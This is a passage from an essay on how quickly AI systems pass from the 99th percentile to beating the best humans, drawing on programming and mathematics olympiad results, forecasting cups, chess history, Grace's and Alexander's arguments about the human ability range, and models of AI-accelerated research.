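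A year later, most of that gap had closed. According to a post on Codeforces by the user dhuamanilu, Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which it released on 12 February 2026. The model had no tools, so it could not run its programs to check them. That rating would have placed it ninth on the February 2025 list, with about a 9% chance of finishing ahead of tourist. The best reported rating had risen by 731 points in 14 months, or 52 a month. At that pace, AI would gain the remaining 401 points in just under eight months, by about October 2026. This estimate is rough because different companies ran the simulations behind the two ratings.

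### Contests against the best programmers

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held each year in Japan, bring together some of the world's best competitive programmers in two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants try to score as high as they can on a problem with no known perfect answer, such as planning a factory's production. In the algorithm division, they look for exact and efficient solutions to mathematical problems.

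OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic final in July 2025. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won after ten hours with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5% according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. The model beat all the other finalists. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that OpenAI's model was not strong enough for that year's algorithm division.

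On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, became the first AI to win one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. It finished ahead of 804 people in four hours, using about $1,300 worth of calls to other companies' models. As with Deep Blue, one win is weak evidence of overall strength. ALE-Agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests. Its results over several contests would have placed it only 66th among AtCoder's active users, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026).

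OpenAI's win in the 2026 algorithm final was much more decisive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. No human solved problems C or E. The system had no internet access. AtCoder ran the match, so the result does not depend on OpenAI's word alone, although OpenAI sponsored the event. OpenAI also won the heuristic division, according to Understanding AI.

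The system needed about three hours for problem D and solved E only near the end. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works at OpenAI, said the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. AI went from the 99.8th percentile, with o3's result in December 2024, to beating every finalist in mid-2026, about a year and a half later.

The interval is shorter if we count university students as the best humans. The finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) give teams of three students five hours and one computer to solve 12 problems. In September 2025, nine months after o3, OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11, according to a company statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The system solved 11 problems on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth. Because 12 is the highest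 possible score, we can't tell from this result how much harder a problem the system could have solved.

Models with no special contest system may have come close to the same level since then. In November 2026 Chinese journalists gave three models a Codeforces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a contest five days earlier. He solved it almost 110 minutes into the two-hour contest. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in under 13 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in under 16, according to 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026). Both programs gave the same answers as a slow but reliable program on 10,000 small cases. The third model, Claude Opus 5.5, set out to test its guess before writing a solution, but the journalists had switched off its tools.

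The comparison is informal because the contestants had seven problems and the models had one, and because the journalists checked the answers themselves instead of submitting them to Codeforces.

### The informatics olympiad and the cost of winning

Results from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, can be compared from year to year. Each country sends only a few of its best students, so the median entrant is a strong programmer. About half of entrants win a medal, and roughly one in 12 wins gold.

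OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points in 2024, at the 49th percentile. In 2025 an OpenAI system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, at about the 98th percentile. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system by the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 in August 2026, while the best of nearly 400 contestants scored 498.27. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа gives the same top human score. AI therefore went from about the median contestant to above the winner in two years, and it took one year to get there from the 98th percentile.

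NVIDIA ran its system during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same time limit and the same 50 submissions per problem as the students. But the system was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. It also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips. Ficek and colleagues accept that the system and the students did not have equal resources.

The system used this computing power to search for solutions in five rounds:

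1. The model writes 200 candidate programs for each problem.
2. The system groups programs that resemble one another and submits one from each of ten groups.
3. The judge returns a score for each part of the problem.
4. The model sees the scores and three of the earlier programs, and writes a new batch.

In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs and ran them on 100 test inputs of its own to choose the final ten. On the 2025 problems, the search raised the average score of an earlier version of the same model from 304 points with a single attempt to 502 after five rounds. The gold threshold was 438.3.

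The margin in 2026 was also less secure than one run suggests. NVIDIA later repeated the contest five times with its standard method and averaged 521.7 points. The lowest run scored 495, slightly below the human winner.

Contest rules affect a model's result as much as computing power does. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points, about average for an entrant, with 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000, it scored 362, enough for gold. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) found that an AI solver scored below the average contestant on every IOI task it compared except one, where the solver was about 29 points above the average contestant but 10 below the gold medallists. A model used without an elaborate search is unlikely to match the performance of the contest systems.

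The search also quickly came to require less compute. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), published in March, describes a small open model that reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems and solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems. Only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. The problems were already public, so this is weaker evidence than a live contest result, but the paper appeared only six months after the ICPC final.

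### The mathematics olympiad and its maximum score

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points, well above the median entrant and one point short of a gold medal. But people first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for one problem, while students have nine hours for all six.

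At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. The contest's own markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own. Five students had perfect scores, so both models were still clearly behind the best students. The gold threshold is also well below the 99th percentile of entrants, since about a tenth of them win gold.

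Models by the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved the first perfect scores in July 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026). AI had therefore passed the 99th percentile and reached the highest possible score within a year.

A perfect IMO score cannot show that an AI is better than the best human, because a student who also gets 42 points ties with it, even if one of them could have solved much harder problems. IMO results can therefore show the year in which AI drew level with the best students, but not the year in which it passed them. This ceiling also makes the last step look shorter than it is, because the score doesn't measure any ability beyond what the six problems require.

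### Forecasting, persuasion and professional work

Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, holds a forecasting cup each season. In the summer cup of 2025, a system by the British start-up Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants, which is close to the 99th percentile. In 2026, an AI won a seasonal cup for the first time, so AI went from eighth place to first in less than a year and a half. But a cup covers only a few dozen questions, so luck plays a large part and the winner is not necessarily the best forecaster. A program can also update all its forecasts every day, which few people have time to do.

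For persuasion, there is a date for when AI reached top human results but none for when it reached ordinary ones. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Debate champions are probably far above the 99th percentile of adults, but no rating system ranks persuaders as Codeforces ranks programmers, so nobody knows whether the world's most persuasive person took part.

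The evidence on paid work does not extend to top human performance. GDPval, a test by OpenAI, compares models with industry experts on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the test came out, but that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Matching the experts means performing about as well as a typical specialist. GDPval does not identify the best accountant or engineer, so it cannot show when models surpass the best people in an occupation.

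The table brings the dates together. An asterisk marks a result that only the developer reported.

| Contest | Above the median entrant | Near the 99th percentile | Level with or above the best human | Time for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm programming (Codeforces, then AtCoder) | By December 2023* | December 2024* | Mid-2026 | About 1½ years |
| Heuristic programming (AtCoder) | No date | By July 2025 | Mid-2026 | At least a year |
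| IOI | By August 2025* | August 2025* | August 2026* | About a year |
| IMO | By July 2024 | By July 2026 | July 2026, a tie at most | Under a year |
| Forecasting (Metaculus Cup) | No date | Summer 2025 | 2026 | Under 1½ years |
| Persuasion | No date | No date | By June 2026 | Unknown |

These times are far shorter than in chess, where programs took 14 years to get from master strength to beating the champion. In algorithm programming, which has the best data, the time was still longer than the "weeks or months" of the original claim. The olympiads are held only once a year, so we can't tell from their results whether a model took a month or the whole year to get from the 99th percentile to beating the best student.

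### The forecast for October 2027

Contests cover only a few skills, so some researchers have tried to compare models with people on many benchmarks at once. *AI Now Surpasses Human Experts in Technical Domains, Study Finds* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news item from March 2026, reported that AI would reach "top-performer" human level by late 2027. Its source is an analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which gives a central estimate of October 2027 and a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028.

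The analysis builds on the "Rosetta Stone" method, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, developed to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known scores:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

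A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have some benchmarks in common, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

The Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models. Average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. The Lab then drew a straight line through the scores of the leading models and extended it to the top performers' score of 4.53.

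On this scale, the distance from a domain expert to a top performer is 1.99, the same as the distance from an average human to a domain expert. If that were right, the top of the human range would be wide.

But among the technical benchmarks, the top-performer level is based on only two scores. A top player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from pictures, and a three-time IMO gold medallist scored 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The medallist's score covers problems of every difficulty, but the Lab entered it as a score on the hardest level alone. This overstates his result and may put the target too high.

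The Lab warns that its human data are sparse. It also left out eight of 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that people find easy and models find hard. With these included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. An interval of ten months seems much too narrow given how uncertain the target is.

Later models allow a rough check. On a related index from Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the Lab's scale they score 2.54 and 2.81, so one unit on that scale equals about 20 index points, and the top-performer level corresponds to about 184. To reach that level by October 2027, the best model's score would have to rise from GPT-5's 150 by nearly 16 points a year, which means reaching 167 by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it scored 167.

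Progress up to September 2026 therefore matched the forecast closely, but this is limited evidence that the forecast was right, because the target score is uncertain. Epoch AI's margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would allow a target anywhere from 167 to 197 points. With a target of 167, AI reached top-performer level in September 2026, but with a target of 197 it will not do so until about the middle of 2028. AI beat the best competitive programmers in contests more than a year before the forecast date, but that is also inconclusive because the forecast concerns an average over many technical skills.

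### Yudkowsky's concession

By 2025, language models had spent several years between the level of the village idiot and that of Einstein. Yudkowsky's chart, which showed only a tiny gap between the two, had seemed to rule this out. When a user of X wrote that the chart was completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism.

In his own defence, he added that he had won the one clear bet his peers made against him on the subject. He also said that the interval was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

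Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started a discussion of this reply on LessWrong. He had long thought of the chart as the clearest case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI, and he complained that they had never publicly reckoned with it. A commenter objected that the chart was about how much room there is above Einstein, and that recent models had no bearing on that. Shlegeris conceded he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told him there was nothing to take back, because Yudkowsky had meant the time it takes to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein.

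Several people answered that a few years is still very short. One pointed out that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024, and two reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad eight months later. Another would call the curve of AI progress almost vertical even if crossing the human range took ten more years and two theoretical breakthroughs.

The programming results partly support them. If GPT-4o was the village idiot among programmers, AI went from that level to beating every AtCoder finalist in just over two years, less than 3% of the field's history.

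Others remembered a much stronger prediction. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had understood him to mean that AI would go from being able to do almost no intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. This person thought many forecasts from the same circle made sense only on that reading. Another participant quoted Yudkowsky's earlier description of a jump that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He was describing AI that improves itself, so the quotation is not direct evidence of what he expected without self-improvement. But his estimate of about a month was specifically for the step from the village idiot to Einstein, and the contest results contradict it.

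A third group doubted that models had reached even the lower level. They thought language models might reproduce human answers without the general ability behind them, and one commenter suggested that progress seemed to slow because models learn by imitation. On this view, the chart's prediction could still come true once AI has human-like general ability. Another participant thought that in many professions, no model could yet do a whole job as independently as the worst professionals do.

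If these doubts are right, contest results reveal little about how fast a crossing in general intelligence would be, because that crossing has not begun. But the doubts do not save the 99% claim, which is about individual tasks and is supposed to hold however the AI is built. A model that outscores 99.8% of Codeforces competitors has passed the 99th percentile at that task, whether or not it could work as a programmer.

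## What determines how long AI takes to pass the top one per cent

Chess programs took about 14 years to get from master strength to beating the world champion. In competitive programming, AI took about a year and a half to get from the 99.8th percentile to beating every finalist, even though the gap in rating points was larger. A chess champion is about 650 points above a master, while tourist, the leading player on Codeforces, was 1,132 points above OpenAI's o3. The two rating systems measure different skills, so the points aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in time seems to come mainly from how fast AI improved rather than how far apart people are.

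### Distance divided by pace

The crossing-time formula becomes simpler if we combine its last two terms into a single rate of improvement:

time = points still to gain ÷ points gained per year

A chart reproduced by AI Impacts shows chess programs taking roughly 40 years to rise from 1300 to 2800 Elo, an average of 37.5 points a year. At that pace, the 650 points from master to champion would take about 17 years. The actual time was 14 or 23 years, depending on which date counts as the end.

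The chart's author apparently drew it before 1993, so its last part is a projection from the earlier trend, which AI Impacts finds approximately correct. Someone who knew in the early 1990s how far programs were from the champion's level and how fast they were improving could therefore have predicted roughly when they would reach it.

The pace has several causes, including faster computers and better programs. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power doubled every two years and each doubling was worth 60 Elo points. Faster computers would then add 30 points a year, and at that rate gaining 650 points would take almost 22 years. Programs on the Swedish rating list gained 58 points a year, so better programming would account for about half of their progress. Each doubling would have to be worth 116 points for faster computers alone to explain all of it.

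Under the same assumptions, a developer who spent 1,000 times as much on computing power would gain ten doublings at once. That would add 600 points, nearly the whole gap between master and champion, without any new idea. The crossing time therefore also depends on how much money developers have held back. Progress in a field can be very fast when someone first pays for a large system.

The distance and the pace have to be in the same unit, and the choice of unit can greatly change how much progress appears to slow. AlphaStar went from the 84th percentile to the 99.5th in 27 days of training, then to the 99.85th in another 17. Its progress slowed by a factor of 28 when measured in percentile points per day, but by less than half when measured in powers of ten of rarity per day. Neither unit measures how much stronger AlphaStar became, but a forecaster who used percentiles would have concluded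 that its training had almost stopped working.

AI Impacts uses the formula to estimate how long programs took to cross the whole human range at Jeopardy, based on the two or three years Watson took to cross the champion range. The project would be surprised if the whole range were less than four times as wide as the champion range, so it estimates that crossing it took at least a decade. This assumes that programs improved at the same pace below the champion range, which nobody has measured.

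The past pace can also be a very poor guide to future progress. AI Impacts quotes an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that in 20 years, robots had covered less than 1% of the remaining distance to human skill at grasping objects. At that pace, they would need about another 2,000 years. The estimate may have described those two decades fairly, but few people would plan on a 2,000-year wait, because a new method can greatly change the pace.

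In programming, the best reported AI rating on Codeforces rose by 52 points a month after December 2024, or about 630 a year. At that pace, closing the 1,132-point gap between o3 and tourist would take 22 months, which is reasonably close to what happened in contests. At the pace of the Swedish chess list, it would take almost 20 years.

### Similar brains and broken machines

Those who expect a fast pace on any task usually reason that human brains are nearly identical. Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that this reasoning is wrong, because the smartest people's brains could be better copies of the same design rather than better designs.

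Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some can drive at several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, and it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast one. A motor enthusiast building his own vehicle without that design work might wrongly think that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best car in the yard. In Grace's example, fixing the slow rocket car takes an afternoon, while bringing the enthusiast's vehicle up to the top speed takes two centuries.

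In people, harmful mutations could be the equivalent of the broken fuel tank. Every generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes some of them because their carriers have fewer surviving children. The number of harmful mutations per person settles at the level where selection removes them as fast as new ones arise.

A simple model shows how this balance could produce a wide range of ability. Suppose that each child has one new harmful mutation on average, and that each mutation lowers a person's expected number of surviving children by 1%:

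average mutations per person = new mutations ÷ harm per mutation = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100

Suppose people have an average of 100 mutations, with an SD of 10 due to chance, and each mutation lowers performance at some mental task by 1.5%. A person with 70 mutations (3 SD below average) would then perform 2.5 times as well as a person with 130, about the range Wechsler found for several simple abilities. Someone at the 99th percentile of performance would have about 77 mutations and the best of 8.2 billion people about 43, so the best would perform 1.7 times as well. A person with no mutations would perform nearly twice as well as the best.

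The numbers are invented, but none of them measures how hard it is to design a better brain. People would differ just as much whether improving the design were easy or impossible. AI Impacts makes the same point about machines in general: breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

This reply removes a reason to expect a fast crossing without giving a reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts accepts this and concludes that we can learn very little about the pace of AI from the spread of human performance. Grace adds that her reply would be weaker if the harm done by a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human, because differences between people would then be a measure of design work.

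AI Impacts suggests that differences in human intelligence could tell us about AI progress, depending on what causes them. If human intelligence were improving rapidly because of new features in the brain's architecture, such features would seem easy to discover. If people became substantially smarter by spending more energy on thinking, larger AI systems should gain a lot from more computing power.

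A reader of Grace's post objected that computers might quickly become better copies of one design, and that a single design might allow a wider range of ability than people show. Grace answered that the best AI is by definition the best anyone has designed. With so much effort going into the field, she thought it would be strange for a good design to exist only in broken copies that were easy to fix.

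The reader's objection looks stronger today than it did in 2015. AlphaZero became a much better player between its first and fourth hours of training, with no change to its design. If a developer's network is too small or hasn't trained for long enough, more computing power may be enough to take it from the 99th percentile to the top. Otherwise the developer has to improve the design, and the similarity of human brains is no guide to how long that will take.

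### Comparisons with other animals

Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutation load, but in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* he worries that this one leaves too much unexplained. Mutations can explain why people differ, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein would be anywhere near as large as the gap between a mouse and an average person. The slow progress of game-playing programs seemed to him to require a gap close to that size.

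He considers the possibility that people use very little of their brains' power when they play chess. He imagines a child with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations a second. A brain that evolved for swinging through trees may have to simulate a chess player just as inefficiently. The strongest players would be those who can apply more of their brains' power to the game.

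This would explain a wide human range in chess, but it predicts a narrow one for tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander's counterexample is driving, which relies on recognising objects and coordinating movement. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander then considers the idea that people are far above every other animal. The further Einstein is above a chimpanzee, the more room there is for other people to be much less intelligent than Einstein and still far more intelligent than a chimpanzee. Alexander compares this with the size of whales. By his account, two subspecies of blue whale differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do. Once there was a way of life in which great size was useful, and a body that could grow, evolution produced animals on a completely different scale, and the same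 may have happened with human intelligence.

If the human range is wide in common sense, scientific planning or political skill, AI that improved steadily would take a long time to cross it. But evolution produced the human lead over other animals quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. AI would then have further to go but would also improve faster, so the crossing could still be quick. He admitted that this didn't match the AI of 2017, when each better chess program or self-driving car took a lot of work.

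Grace's distinction between design and damage makes his idea easier to assess. In a reply under her post, she reasons that if evolution put little pressure on intelligence, the best chimpanzee should be fairly close to the best human, because only improvements in design separate them. Ordinary people could still fall far below the best human, because damage can lower performance without any change in design. Comparing typical chimpanzees with typical people therefore mixes differences in design with differences in damage, and only improving the design resembles the work an AI developer has to do.

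Experiments may be a better way to compare species than analogies with whales, but the relative size of the gaps they find depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. In an oddity problem, an animal sees three objects, two of them alike, and has to learn to choose the odd one out. In one experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children, so the two differences are similar. The ratios are further apart, since the children needed about half as many trials as the monkeys, while the best humans needed less than a fifth as many as the children.

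These results seem to support a wide human range, but the number of trials depends heavily on the procedure. In *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans* (Noble and Thomas, 1985), American college students typically needed only nine or ten trials on simple oddity problems, about a fifteenth of what the best humans needed in the earlier experiment. In *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983), four monkeys needed an average of 970 trials on the easiest kind of problem, even after practising on ten others.

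The hundredfold gap between the students and the monkeys is partly due to differences in how they were tested. The students passed when they got nine out of ten trials right, while the monkeys had to get 36 out of 40 right in a single session. The experimenters also told the students to press the panel that showed the correct object, but the monkeys had to work out that there was a correct object.

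The students' test was also too easy to show how much they differed. Of the 60 students, 22 passed in nine trials, the fewest possible, so the test can't show which of them would have been quickest at something harder. On the hardest version, where the two similar objects shared only one property, the typical student needed 23.5 trials, and three out of ten failed to pass within the 65 allowed. Even within a single experiment, the human range can therefore look narrow or wide depending on how hard the problem is.

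Eyesight also distorts the comparison. Thomas (2019), in *Oddity*, describes the psychologist J. M. Warren's 1965 proposal to compare species by how well they learn to learn. In each problem, an animal chooses between two new objects for six trials. It has to guess on the first trial but should know the answer from the second onwards. Rhesus monkeys chose correctly on 85% of second trials after 400 problems, while rats reached 55% after 1,800, barely better than guessing.

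By 1974 Warren had concluded that the test reflected what animals can see more than how well they learn. Rats, which have poor vision but an excellent sense of smell, rank near the bottom when the test uses visible objects. When Bailey and Thomas gave four rats scented ping-pong balls instead, the rats chose correctly on 87% of second trials in problems 16 to 30. That score is near the top of the scale and compares well with a chimpanzee's results on the visual test.

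Some psychologists doubt that species can be ranked on one scale of learning ability. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, describes the objection that each species' way of learning is an adaptation to its own surroundings, so comparisons between species are not valid. Macphail thinks that work on distantly related species can still be valuable. But the argument about AI depends on the size of the gap between Einstein and the average person, and such experiments could not establish whether that gap is as large as the one between a mouse and a chimpanzee or a hundredth of that size.

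### Learning from people's work

An AI's training is a better guide to how fast it will improve than comparisons with human brains. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Ordinary human work is plentiful, so the model quickly becomes about as good as ordinary people at many tasks. Examples of the very best work are scarce, so a model that learns only by imitation should improve more slowly as it approaches the top.

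Examples of work by the best people are very scarce. Suppose a million people have each published 100 solutions to some kind of problem. A developer who wants a model to imitate the typical contributor can use all 100 million solutions, but the top one per cent of contributors have published only a million, and the ten best people only 1,000. The developer also has to identify those 1,000, and few solutions come with a reliable label of quality. Published solutions usually leave out the false starts that led to the answer.

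On this account, AI that learns by imitating people slows down within the top one per cent because it runs out of examples to learn from. This would happen even if the best human were only slightly better than the 99th percentile. A training method that doesn't rely on imitation might avoid the slowdown.

AlphaStar fits this account well. Imitating recorded human games took it past 84% of players, and the rest of its progress came from playing against versions of itself. Progress on Codeforces also slowed near the top. In December 2023, AlphaCode 2 was at the 85th percentile, a rating of about 1,600. The best AI gained roughly 1,100 points in the year from then to o3, or 94 a month, but only 52 a month over the following 14 months. By then developers were no longer relying on imitation alone, so scarce examples may not be the cause of the slowdown.

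A model that learns from people can also become better than any of them. Suppose 11 people each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority's answer is right 92% of the time. A model that learns to give the most common answer would outperform every person in its training data, because each person's mistakes are usually in the minority.

One real example is the Good Judgment Project, a contest to predict political and economic events, whose organisers combined many people's forecasts mathematically. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the best method of combining them gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86% of daily forecasts.

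Combining answers fails where most people make the same mistake. If each of the 11 people is right only 40% of the time, the most common answer is right 25% of the time. Questions that only the best people can answer are usually of this kind. A model that imitates people could therefore pass the 99th percentile on a test of moderately hard questions and still be far below the best human on the hardest ones.

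### Learning from results

A developer can train a model without expert examples if a computer can check its answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. AlphaZero learned chess this way from the rules alone, which also determined which games it had won.

The model has to succeed occasionally, or it has nothing to learn from. If its chance of solving a problem is one in 100, then 200 attempts produce at least one success 87% of the time. If the chance is one in 1,000, that falls to 18%, and if it is one in a million, 200 attempts almost never produce a success. A developer therefore needs problems only slightly harder than those the model can already solve. AlphaZero had a steady supply because it played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was.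 In mathematics, somebody has to find or generate progressively harder problems, from the level of good students to that of the best researchers.

People also need feedback to become skilled, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews evidence on which professions provide enough of it. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, so they become skilled. Intelligence analysts often face unique cases and may never find out whether they were right. The psychologist James Shanteau listed chess masters, physicists, mathematicians and accountants among the professions that perform well. His list of poor performers included court judges, personnel selectors, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers.

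If AI depends on feedback in the same way, it should pass the best humans soonest in the fields on the first list. A computer can check a proof or a chess game in moments, and can do so millions of times. A developer who wanted to train an AI to choose good employees would have to wait years to see how each hire turned out, and would never learn how the rejected candidates would have done.

But the distance to the top may be short in the fields on the second list, where feedback is poor and experienced practitioners are often not much better than novices. The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent years testing experts' long-term forecasts of political events and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. The person with the best record in such a field may owe it mostly to luck. An AI could then match that person's skill almost immediately, but it might take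 decades to match the record.

People can, however, learn from shorter forecasts. The best participants in the Good Judgment Project, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, had an average error score of 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. (A perfect forecaster scores 0 and a random guesser 0.5.) By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reduced their score to 0.07. A developer building an AI to match the best human forecasters of the first year would have found that they had improved greatly before the system was ready.

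*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds no useful lower limit on how long AI might take to become superhuman, and regards scenarios lasting days or weeks as plausible. The evidence on feedback supports this for tasks that a computer can simulate, as AlphaZero's training showed a year later. It gives much less support for tasks whose real-world results take months to appear, because faster computers don't shorten the wait.

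### When AI speeds up AI research

AI Impacts warns that past crossing times may be a poor guide if AI begins to improve in a very different way, such as by improving itself. If AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI, progress speeds up as they become more able, which shortens the time they take to reach the level of the best human.

How much it falls depends on how quickly the help builds up. Suppose that at the original pace the last stretch would take eight years, about what chess programs needed for the last 450 points. Suppose also that the pace rises in proportion to the ability gained, so that research runs several times as fast by the end of the stretch as at the start:

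time = original time × ln(final speed-up) ÷ (final speed-up − 1)

The crossing takes five and a half years if research is twice as fast by the end, and two years if it is ten times as fast. To finish within a month, research would have to be about 600 times as fast by the end. On Codeforces, where o3's successors would need 22 months without a speed-up, about 100 times as fast would be enough. Feedback that begins only at the 99th percentile therefore has to be extremely strong for the crossing to take weeks, as originally claimed.

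Feedback may begin earlier, however, because an AI can help with research long before it beats 99% of people at a particular task. Progress would then already be fast when the AI reached the 99th percentile, and it could cross the top one per cent quickly. If AI research becomes steadily faster, AI will cross the top one per cent more slowly in the tasks it learns early, such as chess, than in those it learns late.

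The speed-up also depends on the parts of research that AI doesn't do. Suppose that researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and that an AI takes over this work completely and does it instantly. Research becomes only 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4

If an AI instantly did 90% of the work, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99% it would be 100 times as fast. The last few tasks people still do therefore matter more than all the earlier ones, and so do delays such as waiting for a training run to finish. AI could write most of a company's code while the company's research became only slightly faster.

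Progress can continue without new help from people only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose that a 10% gain in ability speeds up research enough to bring a further 5%, which brings 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to 20% and then stop until researchers supply another improvement. If each gain instead brings another nine-tenths as large, the total is 100%. A modest increase in the strength of the feedback therefore makes a much larger difference near the point where each gain brings another of equal size than it does far below that point.

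A major insight could also help AI pass the top one per cent faster, even without any feedback. Grace says in her replies to readers that she had been looking for technologies that made at least 15 years' worth of progress at once, and knew of about five. At their long-run pace, chess programs gain about 560 rating points in 15 years, which is most of the way from master to champion. Grace guesses that big insights have their impact gradually, so she doesn't take them as a sign of especially fast progress.

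## Exceeding people at one task and at every task

A chess rating or a contest result covers one skill, and an AI that is far above people at one skill can be far below them at another. To say that a system exceeds 99% of humans can therefore mean at least four things:

- It beats 99% of people at one task, such as chess.
- Its average score over many tasks is higher than the averages of 99% of people.
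- It beats 99% of people at each of many tasks, though a different 1% may beat it each time.
- It does whole jobs, which combine many tasks, better than 99% of people could.

The narrow-band argument applies to single tasks, and nearly all the crossing times measured so far are for single tasks. Forecasts about science or the economy usually need evidence about something closer to whole jobs.

### One hundred tasks

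Suppose that a system is at the 99th percentile on each of 100 tasks. If people's skills at the tasks were unrelated, a randomly chosen person would have a 99% chance of losing to the system at any one task, but only a 37% chance of losing at all 100:

share of people who beat the system at something = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If skills were perfectly correlated, the same people would be best at everything, and only 1% would ever beat the system.

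Real skills are somewhere in between, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind these scores *g*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *g* usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human test scores, which for a long list of tests means an average correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Some pairs of tests are more closely correlated, such as the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, at 0.72 according to Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). The table assumes that scores on each task follow a bell curve and that every pair of tasks has the same correlation.

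| Correlation between tasks | People who beat the system at one task or more | People whose average beats the system's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | Nobody |
| 0.4 | 29% | 1 in 7,700 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 1 in 725 |
| 0.72 | 13% | 1 in 320 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

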